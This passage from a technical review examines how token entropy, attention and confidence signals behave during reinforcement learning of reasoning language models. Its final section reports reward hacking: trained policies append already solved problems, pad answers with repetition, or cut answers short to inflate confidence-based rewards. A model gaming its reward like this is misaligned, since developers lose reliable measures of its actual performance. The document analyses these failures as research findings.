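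The more basic difficulty for judging a policy's own reasoning is that the model generated none of the answers. An internal state that shows whether a model can recognise a false sentence it is given may not show whether the model has just made a mistake itself.

### Token entropy with attention to an image

If token entropy and attention carry different information, combining them should help. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested this with three frozen vision-language models, which answer questions about images after long written reasoning. It measured attention as the total weight a token gives to the image, not as an entropy. This weight was averaged over six layers and sampled at several points in the reasoning.

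Attention to the image fell during the reasoning in nearly every response. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the part of the image needed for the answer lost more than half of the attention it received at the start. Mean token entropy over the whole response was higher in all nine when the answer was wrong. Entropy over the answer alone was unreliable and was often lower when the answer was wrong.

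Raghu and Pandev then trained logistic regressions on one benchmark and tested them on another. Entropy alone did best. Adding attention to the image often made the predictions worse, because its meaning changed from task to task. To examine this, they fitted a model with a term for the combination:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0+\beta_E E+\beta_V V+\beta_{EV}\,EV+\beta_L L$$

$E$ is token entropy, $V$ is attention to the image and $L$ is response length, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. If a response is one standard deviation below average on both entropy and attention, $EV$ is $+1$. A negative $\beta_{EV}$ then lowers the predicted chance of success for confident responses with low attention to the image.

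On MMMU_Pro, a benchmark of expert-level questions about figures and diagrams, $\beta_{EV}$ was −0.41 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and −0.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In the example above, this term alone multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.66 and 0.54, respectively. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, the coefficient was near zero or slightly positive. On these problems, a model can often read the numbers off a diagram once and then use only algebra, so looking away needn't be a mistake.

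They also tried a simple veto. After using entropy to choose which answers to accept, they rejected the 5 percent of accepted answers with the least attention to the image, then relaxed the entropy threshold until they again accepted 90 percent of all answers. On MMMU_Pro, the veto lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.9 percentage points for GLM and 0.7 for Qwen3-VL-2B. On MathVista, it raised the error rate by 1.2 to 1.9 points for all three models. Of 18 transfers between benchmarks, 6 improved and 12 got worse.

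Raghu and Pandev write that the sign of $\beta_{EV}$ perfectly predicts where the veto helps. They estimated the coefficient on the same benchmarks they used to judge the veto, so its sign describes the results more than it predicts them. The main results also leave out Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU_Pro, where the interaction was strongest. 12 failures in 18 is a poor record for a rule that people have to apply without knowing the kind of task in advance.

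The study suggests that an auxiliary model that reads token entropy and attention needs to learn interactions between them, which a plain linear model can't do. It also needs some way to distinguish between kinds of problems. The study doesn't test either requirement with attention entropy or on text alone.

### Reading a state and reporting it

All these classifiers are separate from the language model. Their success shows that the model's activations or attention contain information that can be used to predict its errors. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or could report it when prompted.

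P(True) allows a rough comparison between a model's reports about itself and what a trained classifier can find in its activations. In the experiment by Ni and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's answers about whether its own steps were correct had a PR-AUC of 0.302, barely above the 0.278 of a random score. A probe of the same model's hidden states reached 0.604, so the activations contained a lot of information that the model's answers left out.

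The comparison isn't equal, since the probe had learned from 32,000 labelled solutions and the model had only the question. Qwen3-8B also produced those labels, which were good enough to train the probe when the model was given the correct final answer. Not having the answer seems to have limited the model more than any inability to compare a step with it.

Even a good score on P(True) wouldn't establish introspection, which requires a report to depend on the internal state it describes. A model can judge its solution by rereading the text, as another model could. A stronger test would change an internal state while keeping the text the same, then check whether the model's report changed to match. The distinction between self-reports and internal states matters in practice for an auxiliary model, because reinforcement learning can directly change the text of a policy's self-report. Attention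 weights and hidden states are harder to target through training, but every update to the policy changes them too.

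## How the signals drift during training

A policy's token entropy usually changes a lot early in reinforcement learning. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems, with no term in the objective to keep entropy high. On average, 73 percent of the fall in policy entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. An auxiliary model trained on the base model's token entropy would be receiving unfamiliar inputs before a tenth of the run was over.

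### Why policy entropy falls

If an update changes each token's logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, the entropy at prefix $s$ changes by

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong to tokens that were already likely. In the plainest policy-gradient method, and if each logit could move independently of the others, the change would be

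$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(s,a)$ is the token's advantage.

Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and always leads to a correct answer, while another has probability 0.1 and never does. Their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, so their logits change by $+0.09\eta$ and $-0.09\eta$, and entropy falls by about $0.036\eta$. If only the rare token leads to a correct answer, the logit changes switch signs and entropy rises by the same amount. Entropy therefore falls when the policy prefers the better tokens, as a policy with some skill usually does. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout the run and was larger on problems that the policy solved more often.

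*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why GRPO's pushes towards correct responses and away from wrong ones don't cancel, even though its advantages average zero within a group. During training of Qwen3-4B-Base, the policy consistently gave correct responses a higher likelihood than wrong ones, so the updates that sharpen the distribution outweighed those that flatten it.

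Cui and colleagues argue that a few extreme tokens cause most of the collapse. They measured each sampled token's contribution to the covariance at the first step of training and found an average of 0.003 across all tokens and 3.1 across the top 0.2 percent. But the top 0.2 percent supplies only 0.006 of the 0.076 that the top half of tokens adds to the overall average, so those tokens aren't the main source of sharpening. The bottom half cancels nearly all of the 0.076, which leaves an average so small that removing the top 0.2 percent would be enough to turn it negative. This explains why a method that restrains very few tokens can change the course of entropy.

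Later tests of the covariance account seem to disagree. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the covariance between log-probability and advantage correlated only weakly with the change in entropy. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that the covariance formula gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, and that its median error for the size of the change was 12.7 percent.

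The two tests used different inputs to the formula. Yu and colleagues used the actual logit changes, which make the formula a first-order expansion of entropy that should work whenever the changes are small. Jin and colleagues used advantages in place of the logit changes. They suspect that this substitution fails because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step. Sharing parameters across prefixes also breaks the assumption that logits move independently. The covariance account therefore correctly describes how a distribution sharpens, but advantages alone poorly predict how entropy will change at the next step.

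### Clipping, stale samples and data

PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far one batch can move the policy. They divide a token's current probability by its probability when the policy sampled it. With the usual settings, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once it falls below 0.8.

The upper clipping limit restrains rare tokens most. A token at probability 0.01 stops gaining at about 0.012, one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, and one at 0.9 can never reach the limit. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) study the limit's effect when a coin flip sets the reward, regardless of the answer. The advantage is then unrelated to probability, so the covariance is zero and the formula predicts no change in entropy. Entropy fell anyway, and they trace the fall to clipping, which the formula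 leaves out. Accuracy sometimes rose under these random rewards, in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, but they conclude that neither clipping nor lower entropy caused the gains.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of clipping with real rewards and varied how many updates the policy makes from each batch of samples. After the first update, the remaining samples come from a slightly older policy, so training on them is called off-policy. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had a policy entropy of 0.366 nats and an average accuracy of 20.40 percent before training.

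| Training setting | Updates per batch | Final policy entropy (nats) | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clipping | 1 | 0.118 | 44.12 |
| Standard clipping | 2 | 0.023 | 44.76 |
| Standard clipping | 4 | 0.018 | 44.99 |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 4 | 0.539 | 43.96 |
| Lower limit reduced to 0.72 | 4 | 0.016 | 43.90 |
| Lower limit raised to 0.88 | 4 | 0.047 | 42.22 |
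| No clipping | 4 | 0.067 | 44.95 |
| Correct responses only | 4 | 0.015 | 42.30 |
| Wrong responses only | 4 | 0.884 | 42.70 |

Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 was enough to turn a twentyfold fall in entropy into a rise. With standard clipping, more updates per batch made entropy fall faster. With the higher limit, they made it rise faster. Across the whole table, final entropy varies by a factor of about 60 while accuracy varies by less than three points. (The accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint on AIME 2025 and the entropies from the end of training, so the two columns may not describe exactly the same policy.)

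Jin and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They argue that likely tokens are sampled more often, so rewarding sampled tokens makes the likely ones even more likely. This explanation is incomplete, because the gradient on a likely token is also smaller, and the two effects cancel on average. By the gap formula, training only on correct responses and training only on wrong responses push the policy in the same average direction at each prefix, so the very different outcomes must come from something the formula omits. Clipping is a good candidate, since it limits how much probability rare tokens can gain in correct responses and limits further losses for tokens that have already become less likely in wrong ones.

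The same experiments tested Cheng and colleagues' method, which adds an entropy term to the advantage to encourage exploration. Final entropy was 0.017 nats, slightly below the 0.018 for ordinary GRPO with four updates. This fits the earlier calculation that most of the added term cancels.

Entropy also ended lower when the training data was less varied. With one update per batch and about 17,000 problems, it ended at 0.118 nats. It ended at 0.029 with 616 randomly chosen problems and at 0.024 with 616 problems from a few clusters of similar ones. The number of problems seems to matter far more than their similarity. When the sets were the same size, the clustered one gave lower entropy in four of five comparisons, but never by more than 0.017 nats. Accuracy with the 616 clustered problems was 45.13 percent, no worse than with the full set.

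### The fitted relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve described all their runs. If $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems and $H$ is policy entropy,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with two constants, $a$ and $b$, fitted to each model and dataset. The curve for Qwen2.5-7B was the same under three different training algorithms. For the Qwen2.5 family, they fitted the constants on the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on programming.

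At $H=0$ the exponential equals 1, so the predicted accuracy is $b-a$. Cui and colleagues treat this as a ceiling, because a policy with no entropy left always writes the same response and has nothing new to learn from. If $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, accuracy would be 34 percent at 0.6 nats, 48 percent at 0.1 and 50 percent at zero, so further training could add only two points once entropy had fallen to 0.1 nats.

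The exponential shape means little at these low entropies because the curve is nearly straight there. At 0.37 nats, $e^H$ is 1.45 and $1+H$ is 1.37. The fit mostly reflects that accuracy rises about as fast as entropy falls, with both changing quickly at first and slowly later. That pattern helps forecast a run, but it doesn't establish that gains in accuracy require a loss of entropy.

Accuracy can rise during training without a large drop in entropy. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy falls below its starting value of 0.366 nats. Entropy ended at 0.309, and accuracy rose from 20.40 to 45.35 percent, about the same as in the run where entropy collapsed. If accuracy followed a fixed curve with entropy, such a small drop in entropy would have come with only a small gain in accuracy. Another run, with a higher clipping limit, ended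 with more entropy than it started with and still more than doubled its accuracy.

Cui and colleagues claim the relation only for runs without such interventions, and they warn that it may not hold for other models or for off-policy data, so the ceiling is best read as a forecast for one training recipe. Their remedy, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Late in training, it kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did. It also raised average accuracy from 38.6 to 40.6 percent with Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent with Qwen2.5-32B.

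Entropy is also a poor general measure of progress. In Jin and colleagues' Qwen runs, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark but +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval was −0.83. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and found no stable order. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still scored 71.0 percent on MATH500 with the larger model, compared with 71.8 percent for GRPO.

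### Overconfidence after training

A policy whose entropy has collapsed gives high probability to nearly everything it writes, including its mistakes. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token in correct and wrong responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct responses clearly higher probabilities than wrong ones. After GRPO, both probabilities were higher and the gap was narrower.

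Jin and colleagues then varied how far entropy collapsed by adding an entropy term to the objective, with coefficients from −0.001 (which rewards low entropy) to 0.002. Overconfidence increased with the collapse, from mildest at 0.002 to worst at −0.001. The gap also narrowed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after GRPO. They describe this as miscalibration and note that it agrees with Bereket and Leskovec (2025), who found that GRPO makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance.

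Their evidence is a gap in log-probability, which doesn't directly measure calibration or ranking. Suppose a correct response averages −0.30 per token and a wrong one −0.40, and training moves these averages to −0.03 and −0.04. The gap is ten times smaller, but the correct response still ranks higher, so the AUROC hasn't changed. Their result is good evidence that a fixed conversion from log-probability to confidence will become too optimistic, but weaker evidence that the policy's probabilities have stopped separating right answers from wrong ones.

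### Which uncertainty disappears

Policy entropy averages over correct and wrong responses, so two quite different changes can lower it by the same amount. Yu and colleagues split the average by outcome. If a share $p_+$ of responses is correct,

$$H = p_+H_+ + (1-p_+)H_-$$

where $H_+$ and $H_-$ are the mean token entropies of correct and wrong responses. Suppose half the responses are correct, with $H_+=0.3$ and $H_-=0.7$, which gives 0.50 nats overall. If training makes three-quarters of the responses correct and changes nothing else, policy entropy falls to 0.40. If accuracy stays at half but $H_+$ drops to 0.1, policy entropy also falls to 0.40. In the first case the policy has replaced errors with correct answers. In the second it has only become more uniform in how it writes correct ones.

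Even that second change could be harmless if the policy only settled on one wording. Yu and colleagues therefore sorted correct solutions by mathematical strategy, checked the sorting with a human audit, and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies. Three strategies count as 3 if they are equally common, but as 1.9 if their shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent. Every training method with usable results reduced variety to some extent. The 3-billion-parameter model kept between 84 and almost 100 percent of its original effective number, depending on the method, and the larger model kept between 86 and 96 percent.

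Losing strategies mattered little for single answers but appeared to matter for repeated attempts. GTPO kept the fewest strategies at both model sizes and had the lowest chance of solving a MATH500 problem at least once in 64 attempts. With the larger model, that chance was 89.6 percent, compared with 93.0 for GRPO and 94.8 before training. Methods that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, but the comparison covers only six methods at one size and five at the other, each run once. Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory.

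They also compared correct and wrong responses to the same questions, using 40 to 57 questions for each trained policy. Wrong responses had higher token entropy in all 12 policies, and the difference was statistically clear in ten. The other two were both trained with GTPO, the method that left almost no entropy. This is some of the better evidence that token entropy keeps part of its meaning after reinforcement learning, because it comes from trained policies and holds the problem constant. However, the comparison doesn't measure how well entropy would rank individual responses, and all the models are from one family.

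Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a single number for useful variety, called effective entropy. It applies the entropy formula to whole responses but counts only the correct ones:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x) = p_+\,H(Y\mid \text{correct}) - p_+\log p_+$$

Random variation among wrong answers no longer raises the score. But the right-hand side shows that the score can still rise because the policy is correct more often, even if its correct answers are no more varied. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the variety of strategies separately.

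All these measures depend on the outcome, which is unknown while the response is still in progress, so an auxiliary model such as a critic can't take them as inputs at a prefix. A developer can still use them after each batch to check what a fall in entropy has removed.

### Attention entropy over a training run

Attention entropy can collapse too, as was first described in pretraining. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2023) found that very low attention entropy went together with unstable training, in which the loss oscillated or diverged. As the query and key weights grow, the scores entering the softmax spread further apart. If a head's scores for two positions differ by 2, it splits its attention 88 to 12, with an entropy of 0.37 nats. If they differ by 10, one position gets almost all the attention and the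 entropy falls to 0.0005 nats. Zhai and colleagues kept training stable by controlling the size of the weight matrices.

That finding concerns networks trained from scratch. It gives little reason to expect the same collapse in reinforcement learning, where the updates are much smaller. Cui and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* found that the separation between tokens with concentrated and diffuse attention persisted during reinforcement learning, but that is a separate question, because tokens can keep their order within a response while the average attention entropy changes.

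Attention entropy can drift even when the heads' behaviour doesn't change, because responses often get longer during training. A head that spreads its attention evenly gains $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of entropy whenever the text doubles in length. Normalised scores also depend on length, so the output of an auxiliary model that takes either version as input could drift simply because the policy writes longer responses.

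### An out-of-date reader

A hypothetical case shows what drift does to an auxiliary model. Suppose a developer trains a reader when the policy's mean token entropy is 0.6 nats. Correct responses average 0.5 nats, wrong ones 0.7, and there are equally many of each. The reader learns to estimate the chance that a response with mean entropy $H$ is correct as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.6-H)}}$$

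The reader gives a typical correct response a 73 percent probability of being correct and a typical wrong one 27 percent. After some training, the policy's mean entropy is 0.1 nats, with correct responses at 0.08 and wrong ones at 0.12. The reader now gives these responses probabilities of 99.5 and 99.2 percent. It still ranks the correct response higher, but it classifies nearly all of the policy's responses as correct.

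If the developer uses the reader only to pick the best of several responses, this causes no problem. If its output serves as the baseline for the advantage, a correct response gets an advantage of about 0.005 and a wrong one about −0.99. Each correct response then has almost no effect on the policy, and learning depends on penalties for wrong ones. The average update may stay the same, since subtracting a baseline normally doesn't change it, but updates will be much noisier. A fixed threshold fails more abruptly. A rule that treats tokens with entropy above 1 nat as decision points will flag fewer and fewer of them.

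Entropy can also rise during training, as it did under the higher clipping limit in the table. An auxiliary model fitted at the start would then have become underconfident. Answer entropy usually tracked correctness better after post-training than before it, so drift does not always damage the underlying signal.

### Ranking, refitting and control

The simplest remedy is to replace each entropy by its rank within the response. If entropy falls uniformly, the ranks don't change. But ranks discard the size of the differences. A response whose entropies run from 0.001 to 0.01 nats gets the same ranks as one whose entropies run from 0.1 to 2, although only the second contains any real choices. Overall sharpening can also change the order of positions, and the rank-based curve in CreditFilter still became outdated. Ranks within a finished response are also unsuitable for a critic, because they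 depend on later tokens.

Dividing each entropy by the policy's current mean entropy preserves relative sizes. In the hypothetical case, the typical correct and wrong responses score 0.83 and 1.17 before training and 0.80 and 1.20 afterwards, so the old reader would need little adjustment. The method works in this case only because every entropy shrank by a similar factor. It also prevents the reader from detecting any real gain in the policy's reliability.

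A developer can instead refit the reader on fresh responses, as POISE does with its probe. Outcome labels require no extra work, but labels for individual steps require a judge or many new continuations. Entropy usually falls fastest early in training, so a reader refitted at regular intervals would be most out of date then. Refitting also changes the function that produces the scores, so a score of 0.7 at step 100 and a score of 0.7 at step 300 come from different functions. If the policy trains on those scores, its reward changes during training. As the policy improves, it produces fewer wrong responses, which leaves the reader fewer examples of the errors it is supposed to detect.

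The third approach leaves the reader alone and controls the policy's entropy. An ordinary entropy bonus does this badly. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held it steady but brought no gain in accuracy over other baselines. Controllers therefore adjust their strength during training according to the measured entropy. Li and colleagues give the objective of one such method, EntroPIC, as

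$$J = (1+\alpha(H))\,J_{\text{pos}} - (1-\alpha(H))\,J_{\text{neg}}$$

where $J_{\text{pos}}$ comes from correct responses and $J_{\text{neg}}$ from wrong ones. When entropy is below the target, a negative $\alpha$ weakens the push towards correct responses and strengthens the push away from wrong ones. Li and colleagues report that the method settles at its target entropy. The controller of Jin and colleagues changes only the weight on correct responses. With a target of 0.2 nats it ended at 0.187, with an average accuracy of 45.66 percent.

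Li and colleagues propose a blunter method, Entrocraft. If entropy falls below a chosen range, it drops responses with positive advantages from the update, and if entropy rises above the range, it drops those with negative advantages. The policy can still learn in either case, because the gap between correct and wrong responses stays positive. Li and colleagues found that a slow linear decline in the target entropy worked better than the other schedules they tried. They report that accuracy kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off.

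Controllers can also fail. Yu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, which stops the updates of a few high-covariance tokens. Late in training, responses ran to the length limit, and the share with a readable final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent.

When a controller keeps average token entropy at the developer's target, an auxiliary model can no longer use that average to infer how far training has progressed or whether the policy has become more confident in its answers. The distribution of entropy across tokens can still change. A mean of 0.2 nats could come from one token in ten at 2 nats with the rest near zero, or from every token at 0.2 nats.

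An auxiliary model fitted before training can lose calibration even when average entropy stays steady. In the run where Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, the share of problems the language model answered correctly more than doubled, from about a fifth to almost half. An auxiliary model fitted before that run would have learned to associate that level of entropy with the initial accuracy, so it would underestimate the accuracy of later responses with nearly the same entropy.

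## What happens when the signal is rewarded

In the cases so far, entropy drifted as a side effect of training on correct answers. If the reward itself depends on entropy or confidence, the policy can raise its reward by changing that measure, which can be much easier than solving more problems.

Several research groups have tested the extreme case, training models with their own confidence as the only reward and without reference answers. Accuracy usually rises at first and then falls. Such a fall is less of a risk when an auxiliary model takes entropy as input but the reward still comes from checking answers, though how much less depends on how the auxiliary model's output is used.

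### How a policy can move the signal

The simplest way to lower token entropy is to sharpen every next-token distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, then produces the same text as before.

The policy can also lower its average entropy by writing text that is easier to predict. If a 400-token solution averages 0.30 nats per token and the policy adds 400 tokens of routine restatement at 0.05 nats each, the average falls to 0.175 nats, although the solution is no better. A reward for low total entropy would discourage this padding, since the total rises from 120 to 140 nats, but the policy could then lower the total by stopping early.

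Some signals can change while the text hardly changes at all. Self-certainty, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a response, is

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log\pi(v\mid s_t)\Big)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over it. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally, including the many thousands that the sampler almost never draws. Suppose two tokens have nearly 0.5 each and 100,000 others have $10^{-10}$ each. Self-certainty is 11.5 nats. If the others drop to $10^{-12}$ each, it rises to 16.1 nats, while token entropy stays at 0.69 and the sampled text is practically the same. Entropy neurons, which rescale all the logits together, and shifts of attention towards a sink can likewise change a reading with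 little effect on what the policy writes.

Developers often put a stop-gradient on the signal to prevent this. As with total entropy, the stop-gradient blocks only the direct path, in which changing the parameters changes the score of a given text. Training still makes high-scoring responses more likely, whatever the reason for their score. With self-certainty, the direct path has a large effect because it includes all those unlikely tokens. With the log-probability of the response, the gradient through the direct path averages to zero, by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the gradient, so the stop-gradient doesn't change the average update.

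### Why rewarding confidence sharpens the policy

Training for reasoning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it was before training. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

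where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. If the reward is the reference policy's own log-probability, $r(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the exponential becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/\beta}$ and

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

The optimum raises every probability to a power above one, which makes likely responses more likely. Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.60 to a wrong response and 0.40 to a right one. With $\beta=0.5$ the exponent is 3, and the wrong response rises to $0.216/(0.216+0.064)$, or 0.77. If the developer then uses the new policy as both the reference and the source of the reward, a second round raises the wrong response to 0.97. The calculation doesn't depend on which response is right, so a right response that started at 0.60 would also have reached 0.97.

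The penalty also holds the policy back less than it seems to. In practice the reward usually follows the current policy, so $r(y)=\log\pi(y)$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = (\beta-1)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy over whole responses. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, no term rewards variety, and the optimum puts all the probability on the reference policy's most likely response. (Many experiments divide the log-probability by length and GRPO then rescales it, so their penalty weights don't translate directly into these exponents.)

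Training on confidence should therefore help where the policy's most probable response is already right. That response can be wrong even when the right answer is more probable overall, because the right answer's probability may be split among several wordings. Suppose six differently worded responses, with probability 0.10 each, reach the right answer, and one response with probability 0.40 reaches a wrong one. The policy gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, but cubing and renormalising the probabilities raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.91.

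Majority voting avoids that problem by rewarding every response whose final answer matches the most common one in the group. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, a wrong answer that starts with 60 percent of responses rises to 92 percent after one round and 99 percent after two. They also trained a policy on four maths problems one at a time, with 1,024 responses per step to make the vote reliable. The majority answer's share of responses rose from between 7 and 15 percent to at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps.

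They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 single problems, this time rewarding the average log-probability per token. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the policy's most likely answer was right, and only made the policy more confident in that answer. In the other three, the most likely answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

However, sharpening doesn't explain every result. He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, using majority voting instead of the correct answers. Majority voting over 1,024 responses from the untrained model gets 50.8 percent of the problems right. If training only moved each problem towards its original majority answer, accuracy would stop near that figure, but it reached 68.1 percent. The problems share one set of parameters, so raising the probability of one answer can change the most likely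 answer to another problem. The derivation leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

### Self-certainty as the only reward

The best-known success with a confidence reward is Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025). Intuitor is a version of GRPO that uses each response's self-certainty as the reward instead of checking the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

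| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO with correct answers | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| 3B, MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| 3B, LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

On maths, Intuitor came close to GRPO without using any correct answers. The larger gain on programming with the 3-billion-parameter model is less reliable, because it disappeared at 7 billion parameters and depended on the penalty weight. With $\beta=0.005$, the smaller model scored 15.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, but with no penalty it scored 8.1 percent, below the untrained model.

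The timing suggests that much of the maths gain came from something other than better reasoning, perhaps mostly from learning to answer in the expected form. After only ten updates, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 percent on GSM8K and 61.8 percent on MATH500, slightly more than at the end of training. Base models often handle chat-style prompts badly, so they can improve quickly by learning the format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, which at first produced repetitive nonsense, went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined these early gains using three confidence rewards and concluded that they came mainly from following instructions, while reasoning improved only a little.

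Zhao and colleagues then used self-certainty directly as a loss, letting gradients flow through it. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while Intuitor stayed stable. Intuitor's stop-gradient therefore prevented this failure. The direct loss can raise self-certainty by lowering the probabilities of thousands of irrelevant tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether this caused the collapse.

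Measuring confidence with a separate model prevents the policy from raising its score by changing the scorer's parameters, but the policy can still raise it by changing the text it writes. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a frozen copy of the base model as the scorer. Around the hundredth update, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The added text raised the average self-certainty, responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. Such padding would probably be predictable to a larger scorer, or one from another family, too.

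Training stayed stable when the current policy did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that letting the score change with the policy prevents this exploitation. That held in their run, but one pass through their 7,500 problems in the standard setup takes only about 58 updates, and other studies found that the stability doesn't last. Zhang and colleagues trained on the same problems with the same penalty weight of 0.005. In most of their base models, accuracy rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes collapsing suddenly. Their Qwen2.5-Math model was an exception and kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little from the start, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the models' low initial entropy.

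### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 maths problems and tuning the settings separately for each reward. The policy failed in different ways depending on the reward, and most of these failures can be explained by the rewards' formulas.

- With majority voting and with self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.
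- With the raw probability of the whole response, the policy wrote shorter and shorter answers. A product of probabilities falls with every extra token, so brevity pays.
- With the average log-probability per token, and with low average token entropy, the policy filled its responses with repetition. Repeated text is very predictable, so each repetition improves the average.

Zhao and colleagues also saw both extremes in response length. Rewarding the raw log-probability quickly shortened responses from Qwen2.5-3B, and dividing it by length made responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B too long.

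Training on majority votes at first matched training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while agreement within each group of responses kept rising. He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch settings, number of responses and penalty, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. A penalty with $\beta=0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Sampling more responses per problem brought it on sooner: the policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for the whole pass with 8 or fewer. A larger vote identifies the majority answer more reliably, so it also pushes the policy more consistently towards that answer when the majority is wrong. Even the most stable settings failed at around 1,000 steps.

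GRPO normalised all five rewards within each group, which is sometimes offered as a safeguard but does not stop the policy from becoming more confident. If all eight responses become more confident by the same amount, none of them earns a higher advantage, but at each step the more confident responses still gain probability at the expense of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps this pressure from fading as the differences in self-certainty shrink. If four responses have a self-certainty of 24.1 and four have 23.9, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the values were 25 and 23.

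The amount of data mattered more than most settings. When He and colleagues trained with majority voting on 32 or 128 problems, the policy stayed stable for 600 updates, but it collapsed with 512 or more. The policy trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from the reference as the one trained on 512. They suggest that a small set lets the policy memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

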